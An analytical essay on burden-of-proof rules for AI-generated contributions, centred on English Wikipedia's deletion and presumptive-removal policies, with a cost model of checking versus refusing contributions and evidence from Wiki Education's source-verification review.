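# Burden-of-proof rules for AI-generated contributions to encyclopedias, software, preprints and standards

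## What a burden-of-proof rule decides and what each default costs

A burden-of-proof rule determines what happens to a contribution when nobody has shown whether it is good. Courts have such rules because a judge must decide the case even when the evidence is inconclusive. Encyclopedias, open-source software projects, preprint servers and standards bodies have them too, usually without the name, because they take in work from strangers and have too few people to examine all of it. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write prose and code, have made these rules more important because they can produce in a minute or so something that takes a volunteer an hour to check.

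Suppose the English Wikipedia receives a draft biography of a nineteenth-century bridge engineer, written entirely by an LLM. The draft reads well and has twelve references, four of them to books that no editor has on hand. It may be accurate, but some of the books may not exist, and nobody has checked.

If the contributor posts the article directly and another editor nominates it for deletion, volunteers discuss it for at least a week. Under Wikipedia's deletion policy, an administrator then deletes the page only if there is a rough consensus to delete it. The contributor could instead submit the same text to Articles for Creation, where experienced volunteers review drafts. The draft stays unpublished until one of them accepts it, and it becomes eligible for deletion after six months without an edit.

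A third route applies if other editors have already established that the contributor has a history of using AI. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content then lets them tag the article, subject to some conditions, and an administrator deletes it if the tag is still there after five days. Anyone may rescue the article, but they must review its text and sources and take responsibility for them. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported in August 2025 that administrators had also gained the power to delete some AI-generated articles more quickly, without the usual discussion.

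The text and what anyone knows about the engineer are the same on every route. The outcome depends on who has the burden of proof and what happens if they don't meet it.

### Burden, standard, presumption, default

The *burden of proof* is the duty to show that a contribution should be kept or removed. Whoever bears it loses if neither side proves its case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) similarly describes the legal burden as the rules that determine which party suffers the consequences of an unproven fact.

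In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) describes a customer who says she left a dress at the dry cleaner's but has lost her receipt. The cleaner's books have no record of the dress, and the judge rules for the cleaner, although nobody has proved that the dress never arrived. Arguing that a claim is false because nobody has proved it true is normally a fallacy, but Walton argues that it isn't one where a rule has already assigned the burden of proof. Likewise, "Nobody has shown that this article is accurate, so it should be deleted" is sound procedure only if the rules require those who want to keep the article to show that it is accurate.

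The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. People confuse the two when they speak of a "high burden", but a rule can set each independently. One example that predates the AI dispute is Wikipedia's deletion policy for biographies of living people that cite no source. An editor tags the page, and an administrator may delete it after seven days unless someone supplies a reliable source. The burden lies on whoever wants to keep the article, but the standard is very low, since one source supporting one statement is enough.

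Lawyers also split the burden itself. In Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012), the *production burden* concerns how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default, and the *persuasion burden* concerns how convincing the evidence must be. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) sets out Prakken and Sartor's scheme, in which the standard of proof belongs to the burden of persuasion. The distinction is useful for software. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern generative AI, cites a rule at Kornia, a computer-vision library, that anyone proposing a functional change must paste in a snippet of local test logs. This is a production burden because a proposal can't proceed without the log, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the code is any good.

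A *presumption* is a conclusion that is drawn from an established fact, such as a contributor's record, and stands until someone rebuts it. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation*, treat it as a status that attaches to a claim and shifts a burden of proof. Macagno and Walton stress its practical use in letting reasoning proceed when there is too little evidence to prove the claim. Presumptive removal on Wikipedia closely fits this account. The established fact is the editor's history of AI use, and the conclusion is that the editor's other contributions also break the encyclopedia's policies where they match in timing and pattern.

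A *default* is what happens to a contribution when nobody has shown whether it is good enough or faulty. Under a *default-reject* rule, it stays out unless someone shows that it is good enough. Under a *default-accept* rule, it goes in, or stays in, unless someone shows a fault. Wikipedia uses both rules. It keeps a disputed page when discussion is inconclusive, but its verifiability policy puts the burden for a disputed sentence on the editor who wants to include it.

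Licensing is the legal setting closest to this one. In Kaplow's model of it, the default is immaterial because the tribunal sees evidence in every case and uses the default only to break ties. Volunteer projects, however, don't examine much of what they receive, so the default determines whether those contributions are accepted.

Few projects use either default in its pure form. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier research on open-source AI policies, in which 78% of the policies permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. These shares overlap, and the typical policy seems to permit AI-assisted contributions with conditions.

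The institutions also differ in what they receive and who reviews it. An encyclopedia receives articles and edits, and on Wikipedia volunteer editors check most of them after they are live. An open-source project receives pull requests, or proposed code changes, and a maintainer reviews each one and decides whether to add it to the project. A preprint server receives research papers before peer review, and its moderators screen for topic and basic form without vouching for the results. A standards body receives drafts of technical specifications, which working groups of engineers debate, sometimes for years, until they broadly agree.

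### Whether a machine wrote it, and whether it is good

The engineer's biography raises two questions of fact: whether a machine wrote it, and whether it is accurate and fit for an encyclopedia. Answering the first does not settle the second, because an LLM can write a sound article and a person can write a terrible one.

Rules often restrict a whole class of contributions because many of them have problems. Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits editors from using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, with a few exceptions, because such text "often violates" core content policies. The prohibition also covers text that violates none of those policies.

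Using a text's origin as a stand-in for its quality saves a great deal of labor, because origin is much easier to estimate. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* illustrates the difference. It is a 2025 review by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports courses whose students write for Wikipedia. The organization did not consider AI use a problem in itself as long as the content was accurate. Its chief technology officer ran 3,078 new articles through an *AI detector*, software that estimates whether an AI system wrote a text, and the detector flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month reading those 178 articles to learn whether they were accurate.

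How much good work such a rule throws away depends on how often text suspected of being AI-generated is good, and there is little evidence on that. *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC*, an analysis of a sample of Articles for Creation drafts, found that reviewers had raised AI concerns about 16% of them at some stage. Thirteen drafts that reviewers eventually approved had earlier been flagged in this way. But their creators may have rewritten them before approval, so the figure does not establish that the text was good when it was flagged.

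A contribution's origin sometimes matters regardless of its quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists provenance and accountability beside quality among the reasons that projects give for restricting AI contributions. *Provenance* means where a contribution came from, including who or what wrote it and who holds rights in it. Showing that generated code works should fully answer a concern about bad code, but it doesn't address a concern that the code may be under someone else's copyright. If a project bans AI contributions for both reasons, a contributor can't tell what would count as an answer.

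Each question also needs its own burden of proof. Under presumptive removal, editors who want to remove an article must first link to a discussion that justifies the finding of AI use. The burden then shifts to whoever wants to keep the article, who must show its quality. A rule could instead require contributors to prove that no AI was involved, but proving a negative is difficult. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* notes that courts can take this difficulty into account when they apply the burden of proof. Detectors do not remove the problem, because they flag some human work and miss some AI-generated work.

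### The break-even arithmetic

The better default depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a contribution is good. Let *V* be the value lost if the institution refuses a good contribution (a *false deletion*), and *D* the harm done if it keeps a bad one (a *false acceptance*). Let *c* be the *verification effort*, the time and skill needed to check whether a contribution is good. For now, assume the check is always right.

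Count refusal as zero. Then the other two choices have these expected payoffs:

- Accept without checking: pV − (1 − p)D
- Check, and keep only what is good: pV − c

Accepting a contribution unchecked is better than refusing it unchecked when pV > (1 − p)D, or p > D/(D + V). Checking is better than refusing when pV > c, or p > c/V. Checking is better than accepting unchecked when the harm it prevents, (1 − p)D, exceeds c, or p < 1 − c/D. Checking is therefore the best option only when p is between c/V and 1 − c/D. If c is VD/(V + D) or more, no value of p makes checking the best option.

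These formulas come from Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, an economic model of readers who can ignore, verify or trust a research paper. In the model, *p* is the author's reputation. Kuhle notes that the same rule describes a journal, which can reject a paper at the editor's desk (ignore), send it to referees (verify) or accept it on the author's name (trust). The work is theoretical and presents no data, but the break-even points follow from algebra and apply equally to an encyclopedia article or a pull request.

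Suppose, for illustration, that refusing a good article wastes four hours of volunteer work (V = 4) and keeping a bad one leads to twelve hours of volunteer cleanup (D = 12). Without checking, the cutoff for accepting an article is a 12/16, or 0.75, chance that it is good. A one-hour check is worthwhile if that chance is between 0.25 and 0.92. For a two-hour check, the range narrows to between 0.50 and 0.83. For a three-hour check, it shrinks to the single point 0.75, and checking is no longer worthwhile.

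| Chance that the contribution is good | Refuse unchecked | Accept unchecked | Check, c = 1 | Check, c = 2 | Check, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | −8.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| 0.40 | 0 | −5.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

*Expected payoff in volunteer hours, with V = 4 and D = 12.*

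The better default can still waste a lot of work. If, for example, seventy of a hundred contributions are good but only checking can show which, refusing them all might lose 280 hours of good work, while accepting them all might create 360 hours of trouble. A default-reject rule is then correct, even though it wrongly refuses seventy contributions. Checking every contribution would reduce the total to 100 hours if each check took one hour, or 200 if each took two. Three-hour checks would take 300 hours, more than would be lost by refusing everything.

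"More likely than not" is also a poor standard for these decisions, because the cutoff, D/(D + V), equals one half only when the two errors do equal harm. Kaplow makes this complaint about the legal rule of the same name and compares it with medicine, where nobody would decide on surgery just by asking whether the patient is more than 50% likely to have the disease. A doctor would also ask how much the operation helps the sick and harms the healthy. Wikipedia's editors appear to reason similarly about pages on relatively unknown living people, where a bad article does more harm. An inconclusive discussion normally leaves a page in place, but if the subject of such a page has asked for its removal, an administrator may delete it even without a clear consensus.

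Evidence affects the decision by changing *p*. A cutoff of 0.75 is the same as odds of three to one, which is D divided by V. A reviewer multiplies the starting odds by how many times likelier the evidence is to accompany a good contribution than a bad one, and accepts if the product exceeds three. If 40% of a class of contributions are good, the starting odds are two to three, so the evidence must be more than 4.5 times likelier to accompany good work than bad. A pasted test log might meet that threshold if careless contributors rarely bother to produce one, but not if an LLM could fake the log as easily as it wrote the code.

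Machine origin is evidence of this kind, and its weight depends on how long a check takes. Suppose 80% of human-written contributions to a project are good, and 40% of machine-generated ones. (These figures are invented too.) If a check takes one hour, both groups fall inside the band, and the sensible policy is to check everything and ignore who wrote it. If it takes two hours, only the human-written work is worth checking. At three hours, a reviewer would accept the human-written work unread and refuse the machine-generated work unread. On this reasoning, a ban on machine-generated work makes the most sense where review is slow, and is harder to justify wherever someone finds a quick and reliable test.

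Kuhle also shows that *c* can rise when papers become easier to write, because the same pool of readers receives more papers and each hour of their attention becomes more valuable.

### What the formula leaves out

Real checks miss some errors, and Kuhle allows for this in a footnote. If a one-hour check in the example catches four bad contributions in five, it is worth doing when the probability that a contribution is good is between 0.53 and 0.90. For a perfect check, the lower limit was 0.25. Nearly all the loss is at the lower end, where contributions are more likely bad than good and even a few misses, at twelve hours each, cancel the gain from checking. Checkers also reject good work, which narrows the range from both ends. Reviewers at Wikipedia's Articles for Creation, for example, know its policies but often don't know the subject. *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and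 Halfaker, 2014), a study of that queue from well before LLMs, quotes a contributor whose draft a reviewer declined for inadequate references, although all of them were to medical journals. A second reviewer, found through Wikipedia's medical editors, accepted the draft within an hour with the references unchanged.

The formula also treats each decision as final, but most decisions on Wikipedia can be reversed. After an uncontested "proposed deletion", any editor can have the page restored by asking an administrator. If half of all wrongly deleted articles were restored with no effort, *V* in the example would fall from four hours to two, the unchecked cutoff would rise to 0.86, and a two-hour check would no longer be worthwhile. Reversibility therefore favors acting first and correcting later. Likewise, if editors soon catch and repair most bad articles, *D* falls, and accepting articles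 unchecked becomes more reasonable.

How far this holds depends on whether anyone reverses the mistakes. Only administrators can view deleted pages, so the person most likely to notice a mistaken deletion is the one who wrote the article. Schneider and colleagues observed that many newcomers post their text and never return, even when a review comes back within four minutes, so for them a reversible refusal is in practice permanent.

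Contributors also respond to the rules, so *p* depends partly on the rule. Much of Kaplow's article concerns this problem in law. A rule that makes liability easier to establish deters harmful acts, but also harmless ones, because people fear a mistaken judgment. The effort of applying has a similar effect, because people apply only if they expect the benefit to be worth the trouble. Suppose a project receives fifty good and fifty bad pull requests, then starts to require test logs, and the requirement drives away half of the bad contributors and a tenth of the good. The share of good work rises from 50% to 64%, but the project also loses five good contributions, which won't appear in any count of refusals because nobody submitted them.

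Schneider and colleagues looked for this effect on Wikipedia. They counted how many articles by new page creators survived at least thirty days, and found a clear drop in early 2011, around the time newcomers were moving to the review-first queue. Review was fairly quick, with 65.5% of first reviews done within a day of submission. But newcomers never submitted 29.4% of their drafts, and drafts in the queue attracted fewer collaborators than articles posted directly. Schneider and colleagues conclude that review before publication reduced newcomers' output. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and the timing doesn't match well, since survival fell in February 2011 but the sharp rise in drafts began in the middle of that year. Thirty days' survival is also a lenient test of quality, because a bad article passes if nobody notices it.

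Refusing a contribution may not stop someone from trying again if they want only the credit for having submitted. In Kuhle's model, authors gain something from each paper they write even if no one reads it, such as a longer publication list, so they keep writing when readers ignore them.

The formula adds up hours that different people bear. The reviewer spends *c*, the contributor and future readers lose *V*, and *D* falls on readers and whoever cleans up. Schneider and colleagues report that "rejecting articles is safest" for a reviewer, because other editors publicly scold those who let a bad article through, while a wrongly declined draft goes back to its author with little fuss. In the example, a reviewer who feels all of *D* but only a quarter of *V* has a personal cutoff of 0.92. That reviewer does better by declining than by doing even a one-hour check, although the encyclopedia as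 a whole would gain from the check.

Similar complaints are common in software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Baltes and colleagues of 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about low-quality AI content, which found that review friction was one of three main themes. People who post about a problem are not a random sample of those who encounter it, so the analysis is much better evidence of what bothers reviewers than of how many hours they lose.

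Verification is also rarely done just once. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader who wants to rely on it has to reconstruct the reasoning. The three-hour check before acceptance in the example does not look worthwhile under the formula, which leaves out these readers' time. If the check spares ten of them half an hour each, it saves five hours, provided that the checker leaves a record they can trust.

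Some projects respond by demanding evidence from contributors, such as logs or steps to reproduce a result, which shifts work from reviewers to contributors. *To Ban or not to Ban?* found such demands in half of the projects that set AI-specific boundaries and in 31% of those that relied mostly on their existing quality checks. A contributor who has already run the tests can paste in the results in a minute, but one without the means to run them may have to give up even if the code is good.

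## English Wikipedia: from deleting obvious cases to presuming against a contributor

English Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which long predates chatbots, requires anyone who wants a disputed sentence in an article to cite a source for it. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a reader who clicks through to the source should be able to find the claim there. Even a true statement fails this test if the cited source doesn't contain it.

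Machine-generated text falls under the same rule. Notabilias' *Footnotes that point to nothing* (2026), a post on a commercial blog, quotes Wikipedia's advice page on LLMs, which puts the burden on whoever adds or restores text known to have come from one. The advice page is only an essay and binds nobody, but the policy behind it does. As Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, in *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, explains, this is why the encyclopedia has no single AI policy. Its existing content policies already covered many of the problems that led other platforms to write one. (AI Cleanup is a group of volunteers who have hunted for bad AI text since 2023.)

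A contributor who posts unchecked LLM output has formally failed to meet the burden of proof, but the text stays until somebody disputes it, and a careful editor who wants to dispute it has to open the sources and read them. Editors used to avoid much of that work by assuming that someone who wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject had probably read the sources. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) quotes its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, as saying at a September 2026 panel that AI "really breaks down those signals". The contributor still had the formal burden, but the work of checking shifted to whoever doubted the text. Most of the AI rules that editors have adopted since August 2025 reduce that work by letting them remove text on evidence that is easier to gather than reading its sources.

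Wikipedia editors had considered a milder policy on large language models (LLMs), but it never gained consensus. It would have allowed LLM output if the contributor checked it by hand, including its references, and disclosed which model they had used. Other editors could have summarily removed text that broke these conditions. One weakness was that a contributor who doesn't check the text has little reason to disclose where it came from. Editors had also discussed a ban in 2023 but judged it too harsh because some of them found the tools useful.

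### G15: evidence that nobody read the page

Editors adopted the first strong rule, speedy deletion criterion G15, in August 2025. It lets an administrator delete a page at once if it is apparent from the page that only an LLM could plausibly have produced it and that no person can have reasonably reviewed it.

The accepted signs are sentences in which the chatbot addresses its user, stray technical markup from a chatbot, and references that don't exist or make no sense. *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, from heise online, gives "Here is your article about…" as an example of the first. Anyone who had read the page before posting it would have removed these, so they are evidence that the contributor didn't check the text as much as that a chatbot wrote it. A contributor who used an LLM and then checked the result carefully did not risk having the page deleted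 under G15.

The standard of proof is high, which suits a deletion made without discussion. Editors must first rule out innocent explanations such as a typing error or a dead link, according to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the rules as of October 2026. A single bad citation isn't enough, and neither is an AI detector score, however high. The page's creator can contest the nomination through a button on the page and give reasons on its talk page. After deletion, the creator can ask the administrator to reconsider, or can request a formal review.

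One supporter of faster deletion told 404 Media that generating bogus content quickly is a problem unless editors can delete it "just as quickly". Under the ordinary procedure, a page that opened with a chatbot's greeting could stay up for a week while volunteers discussed it. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of AI Cleanup, supported faster deletion but called it a band-aid that left the larger problem in place.

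That assessment looks right, because the signs have become less common. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview that Lebleu gave to *IEEE Spectrum*, describes the change. In 2023 and early 2024, volunteers could search for stock phrases such as "rich cultural heritage". By 2025 they were relying on habits of sentence structure that count as evidence only when several appear together. They also look at conduct. Posting five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes is suspicious however they are written. Wholly invented references have become rarer too, since chatbots can now look up real ones. G15 covers none of the newer clues, so a contributor can avoid it by deleting the chatbot's greeting without correcting any factual errors.

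### From "no new articles" to a ban on generated text

Wikipedia's next rule, a guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs), consisted of two sentences in November 2025. The first said that LLMs can be useful but are bad at creating entirely new articles, and the second told editors not to use them to generate new articles "from scratch". G15 allowed machine text that a person had reviewed, but under the new guideline, review no longer excused a new article written by an LLM.

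The two-sentence guideline still let an editor have an LLM write six new paragraphs for an existing article, or argue that an article built from a page of notes wasn't made from scratch. It also had no removal procedure, so editors who suspected a breach had to use G15 if its signs were present and the slower ordinary routes otherwise. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

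They replaced it on 20 March 2026, by 44 votes to 2. The ban also covers rewriting and text added to existing articles. The immediate reason was workload. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said that more and more reports to administrators concerned LLMs and that "editors were being overwhelmed". The 46 voters are a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's editors, and editors who join policy debates probably do more cleanup than most. The margin is still striking, because the community had found a ban too harsh three years earlier.

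There are two exceptions. Editors may ask an LLM to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after reviewing them, provided the LLM adds no content of its own. They may also use an LLM to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance.

The first exception is reasonable but hard to enforce, because nobody else can see the editor's own draft. In Wiki Education's courses, many participants whose text a detector had flagged said they had only used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to copy-edit. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Grammarly's smallest corrections never set off the detector, but text from its more advanced writing features did. Students may consider both copy-editing, although only the first clearly fits the exception. The guideline warns that even permitted refinements can change a sentence until the cited source no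 longer supports it. It doesn't specify whether an editor who relies on the exception must prove that it applies or the accuser must prove that it doesn't.

Translation has caused a different problem, in which errors reach articles even though translators were told to check the chatbot's output. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes OKA, an organization that pays contractors, many of them in poorer countries, to translate articles. OKA told them to paste an article's opening section into Gemini or ChatGPT, keep suggestions that improved the text without changing its meaning, and check what the chatbot had produced. A rule that relies on human review depends on how carefully contributors do it, which other editors can't observe.

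Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, stylistic or linguistic signs alone don't justify sanctions, because some people write like an LLM. Editors should also consider whether the text complies with the content policies and what else the accused contributor has recently done. This standard applies to sanctions against people, not to removing a paragraph, which an editor can do under the verifiability policy whoever wrote it.

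In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years reports being wrongly accused of adding AI-generated content to an article that was mostly the editor's own work. The editor complained to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopedia, and both dismissed the complaint. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, but it illustrates how hard it is for an accused author to prove that text was not AI-generated.

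Other pages of Wikipedia's rules had meanwhile added clauses on AI, and the burden of proof varies with what is at stake. Editors may strike out or collapse a comment on a discussion page if an LLM obviously wrote it. Advice to blocked users warns that administrators will probably reject an appeal that reads like AI without considering it further. A wrong guess does more harm when it concerns somebody's only appeal than when it concerns a comment.

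Older rules cover programs that edit on their own. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, but only with approval and under a person's supervision, and editors have blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist. With such an account, unlike a human editor's, editors do not need to work out who wrote the text.

Since 24 September 2026, a feature called Paste Check has been on by default in English Wikipedia's visual editor. It looks for long pasted passages that carry hidden information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek, as 林 explains. The contributor sees a warning and must either remove the text or give a reason for keeping it. This is a very light production burden. The check catches people who don't know the rule, but anyone who strips out the hidden information before pasting won't see the warning.

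### Presuming against a contributor

All these rules still required editors to examine contributions one at a time, which is slow when one account has added text to two hundred articles before anyone notices. The 2026 guideline on presumptive removal lets editors judge text they haven't examined by what they know about its contributor.

The process starts with the editor's status. At least one of four things must be true:

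- Administrators have blocked the editor for AI use, even if the block covers only part of the site.
- The editor is inactive, meaning no more than five edits to articles in the last 30 days.
- The editor has disclosed using AI and agreed to a clean-up of past edits.
- Editors have reached consensus on a noticeboard that presumptive removal is appropriate.

Three of the four involve an admission or a decision by others, but inactivity is not evidence of AI use. It is presumably included because there is no point in waiting for an answer from someone who has left. But the definition is so broad that a newcomer who posts one article and makes no other edits is "inactive" from the first day, as are most occasional editors. Only the remaining requirements protect these editors.

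If the ground is a block that is still in force, the block must not be under appeal or discussion, and the blocked editor must have had time to appeal, usually about a week. Most importantly, the contributions to be removed must match, in timing and pattern, other edits that editors have judged "very likely" to be AI-generated. Editors therefore have to work out when the person started using AI. Contributions made before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, are very unlikely to qualify.

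Once that is established, an editor can revert the contributor's additions to existing articles without reviewing them. The edit summary should link to the discussion that justifies the removal and invite others to reinstate the text if they will take responsibility for it. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content recommends giving a reason specific to the article but doesn't require one.

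Whole articles go through the five-day route, which is open only if the contributor is the article's sole significant author. After five days, an uninvolved administrator checks whether the nomination met the requirements. If it did and the tag is still there, the article is deleted. The administrator is checking the case against the contributor and doesn't have to find anything wrong with the article.

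An editor who objects to a presumptive deletion takes on the burden of proof for all of the text. This includes checking the sources, and may include rewriting the article to fix its tone or remove a possible copyright violation, and winning consensus if others still object. The same duties apply to an editor who asks to restore a deleted article. Someone who repeatedly restores text that breaks the policies can expect sanctions. Editors can propose the same article for presumptive deletion repeatedly, but for ordinary uncontested deletion only once.

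The presumption depends on two inferences. The first is that the contributor's other edits are also machine-generated. Timing and pattern support this, and a noticeboard discussion can test it. The second is that machine-generated text breaks the content policies. No one has to show this for the particular contributor, because the guideline bases it on the general experience behind the March ban. The presumption still applies to an editor who used an LLM unusually well, and somebody has to check the sources to rebut it.

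The guideline refers readers to an older rule with the same structure. Under Wikipedia's copyright policy, once a contributor has a proven history of extensive copying, editors may assume that the person's other major contributions are also copied and remove them. The reasons are similar, since copying from a printed book can take hours to prove and people who do it once usually do it often. But copied text can be accurate. The objection is that someone else holds the rights, and an editor can resolve that by rewriting the passage from the same source. Rewording doesn't fix a machine-generated claim that its source doesn't contain. The editor has to find support for the claim or remove it, so AI text generally takes more work to save.

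The copyright rule also starts from proven violations, whereas an established case of AI use shows only that the contributor used a prohibited tool. For text added before the March ban, the tool may not even have been prohibited, because until November 2025 no guideline forbade drafting an article with an LLM if the editor checked it properly.

The main argument for the presumption is that checking all of a contributor's articles can take more volunteer time than the good ones are worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor has posted 40 articles and each takes two hours to check. Volunteers check ten and find nine unusable. If the other 30 are similar, three are good. As before, let a good article be worth four hours of volunteer work. Checking all 30 would then take 60 hours and save articles worth 12. Removing them unread is clearly better, and would remain so until half of the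 30 were good. The presumption's reliability depends on the sample, and there is hardly anything to sample when a newcomer has posted two articles and left.

The main objection is that the process relies on other volunteers to rescue articles worth keeping. Five days is a short time for someone with the right books to come across the tag, and the person who knows the sources best has usually been blocked or has left. An unopposed deletion may mean that the article was bad, or that nobody had time to check it. The burden has moved from volunteers who want text removed to no less busy volunteers who want it kept.

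Some evidence suggests that objecting to a deletion used to be too easy. In 2025, Wiki Education proposed several articles for ordinary deletion because their AI-generated content was entirely made up, but other editors removed the tags. Editors can remove an ordinary tag without checking anything. Presumptive removal would have required them to open the sources first, and they would presumably have found that the content was made up.

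### What checking the sources showed

Wiki Education's review is the best evidence on whether the second inference holds. Of the 178 articles that the detector Pangram flagged, only 7% cited sources that didn't exist. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

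林 gives an example from AI Cleanup's records, an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. Its AI-written passages cited real German and French publications, but the content was off the subject, and the French source was about a different organism. An editor who checked only that the references existed would have accepted the passages.

Seven percent of the 178 articles is about 12, and two-thirds is about 119. Under G15, fake references alone would have exposed roughly one article for every ten that failed verification. Leftover chatbot phrases may have exposed a few more, but *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that most of the edits Wiki Education later reverted looked acceptable at first glance.

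A claim that fails verification may still be true, but Wiki Education argues that nobody can tell, so an editor has to research it afresh. Its staff spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the contributors had probably spent writing them. One person working full-time for a month could have spent about 54 minutes on each of the 178 articles, and four people about three and a half hours. The organization also concluded that checking an AI-generated article takes its staff much longer than researching and writing one themselves. If that holds generally, it is a strong argument for removing such articles unread, however likely they are to be good, because replacing them would take less time than checking them. The argument assumes that someone will write the replacement, which may take years for an obscure subject.

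Staff read only the flagged articles, so the review does not show how often students who wrote their own text cited the wrong source. Presumably some did, so some of the failures may be ordinary beginners' errors. The reviewers knew that the articles had been flagged, which could have made them stricter. All the contributors were in supervised programs, unlike the promoters and hobbyists who write much of what Wikipedia receives. More than two-thirds of the 178 articles failed, but up to 59 did not, and a rule that removed every flagged article unread would have discarded those too.

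The articles also date from 2022 to mid-2025, and chatbots have improved since. In June 2026, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales acknowledged the improvement but still called their fabrications "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). At the September 2026 panel, Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail at tying a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who teaches with Wikipedia, said he could always find some point at which his students' flagged text failed verification. His test is stricter than the 2025 review because one bad footnote is enough to fail a text, and human-written articles might not do well on it either.

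Wiki Education has adopted a different rule from Wikipedia's own. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the contributor to quote the source paragraph that supports each claim. If the contributor can do this, the text may return. The flag shifts the burden of proof to the contributor, but Wiki Education says explicitly that it doesn't treat a flag as proof of AI use. Contributors are best placed to meet this burden because they are supposed to have the sources open already. The rule would often fail on Wikipedia at large, since many contributors never come back to answer.

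Results so far are encouraging. Wiki Education extrapolated from the earlier trend that about 25% of participants would add AI-generated text to live articles in the second half of 2025, but the actual figure was 5%. Of 6,357 new editors that autumn, 217 set off more than one alert. In its university courses, the flagged share of what students added peaked in spring 2025 and had fallen to just above 10% by July 2026. There was no comparison group, and because training, automatic emails and the removals all began together, their effects can't be separated. Some participants may also have learned to disguise the text, and Wiki Education admits it has no good way to measure what Pangram misses.

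### Did AI swamp the draft queue?

If AI had flooded Wikipedia with bad drafts, reviewers at Articles for Creation should be declining a larger share of submissions. Samwalton9-WMF (2025), of the Wikimedia Foundation, set out to find the order of magnitude of this effect in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process*. A colleague's first attempt was inconclusive and found no significant spike in acceptances or deletions since 2023.

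A second attempt counted submissions by the standard edit summary that the submission form generates, including those for drafts that administrators had since deleted. Monthly submissions in 2025 were about 23% above the previous average, but fell in the second half of the year. Reviews rose by about 25%, and the share of drafts that reviewers accepted did not clearly change.

Acceptances and refusals rose by about the same proportion, although Samwalton9-WMF had expected the additional submissions to be of low quality and refused more often. The queue was therefore producing more articles as well as more work. Taken at face value, this suggests that the additional drafts were not mostly junk. A default-reject rule strict enough to keep the volume down would also have lost the additional articles.

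The measured acceptance rate may be misleading because it omits drafts that administrators deleted without a formal review. They tend to delete the most blatant AI pages this way, especially since G15. If they deleted many, the true acceptance rate fell. Acceptance also depends on which drafts reviewers choose to take on. During a drive to clear the backlog in November 2023, the rate rose from about 16% to about 31%, apparently because volunteers reviewed long and difficult drafts that had been waiting. Swings of that size could easily hide a change in quality.

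The more worrying possibility is that reviewers accepted text they would have refused if they had read the sources. Wiki Education's staff found that unverifiable articles usually passed a cursory look. A steady acceptance rate is consistent with the new drafts being as good as the old ones or only appearing to be. Determining which is true would require checking the sources of a random sample of accepted drafts from before and after 2025.

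The number of different drafts rose by only about 13%, because one draft can go through the queue several times. The average draft therefore came back about 9% more often than before, and nearly half of the added workload seems to have come from resubmissions. Chatbots may be part of the reason, as they make it easy to revise and resubmit within minutes of a refusal. But a backlog drive has the same effect, since faster reviews prompt faster revisions.

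### How much of the new text is machine-generated

Estimates of the AI share depend on the detector and the pages it is applied to. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on pages created in August 2024. They set the thresholds to wrongly flag only about 1% of pages from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged about 5% of roughly 3,000 new English articles as AI-generated, which the researchers treat as a lower bound.

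Lebleu later worked with Pangram's makers on a similar count. According to Le Fil IA, the detector flagged around 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. Lebleu considers these figures a cautious minimum, because Pangram flagged nothing written before ChatGPT and so probably errs by missing AI text. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 estimate, because they include drafts, which anyone can submit, and come from a different tool.

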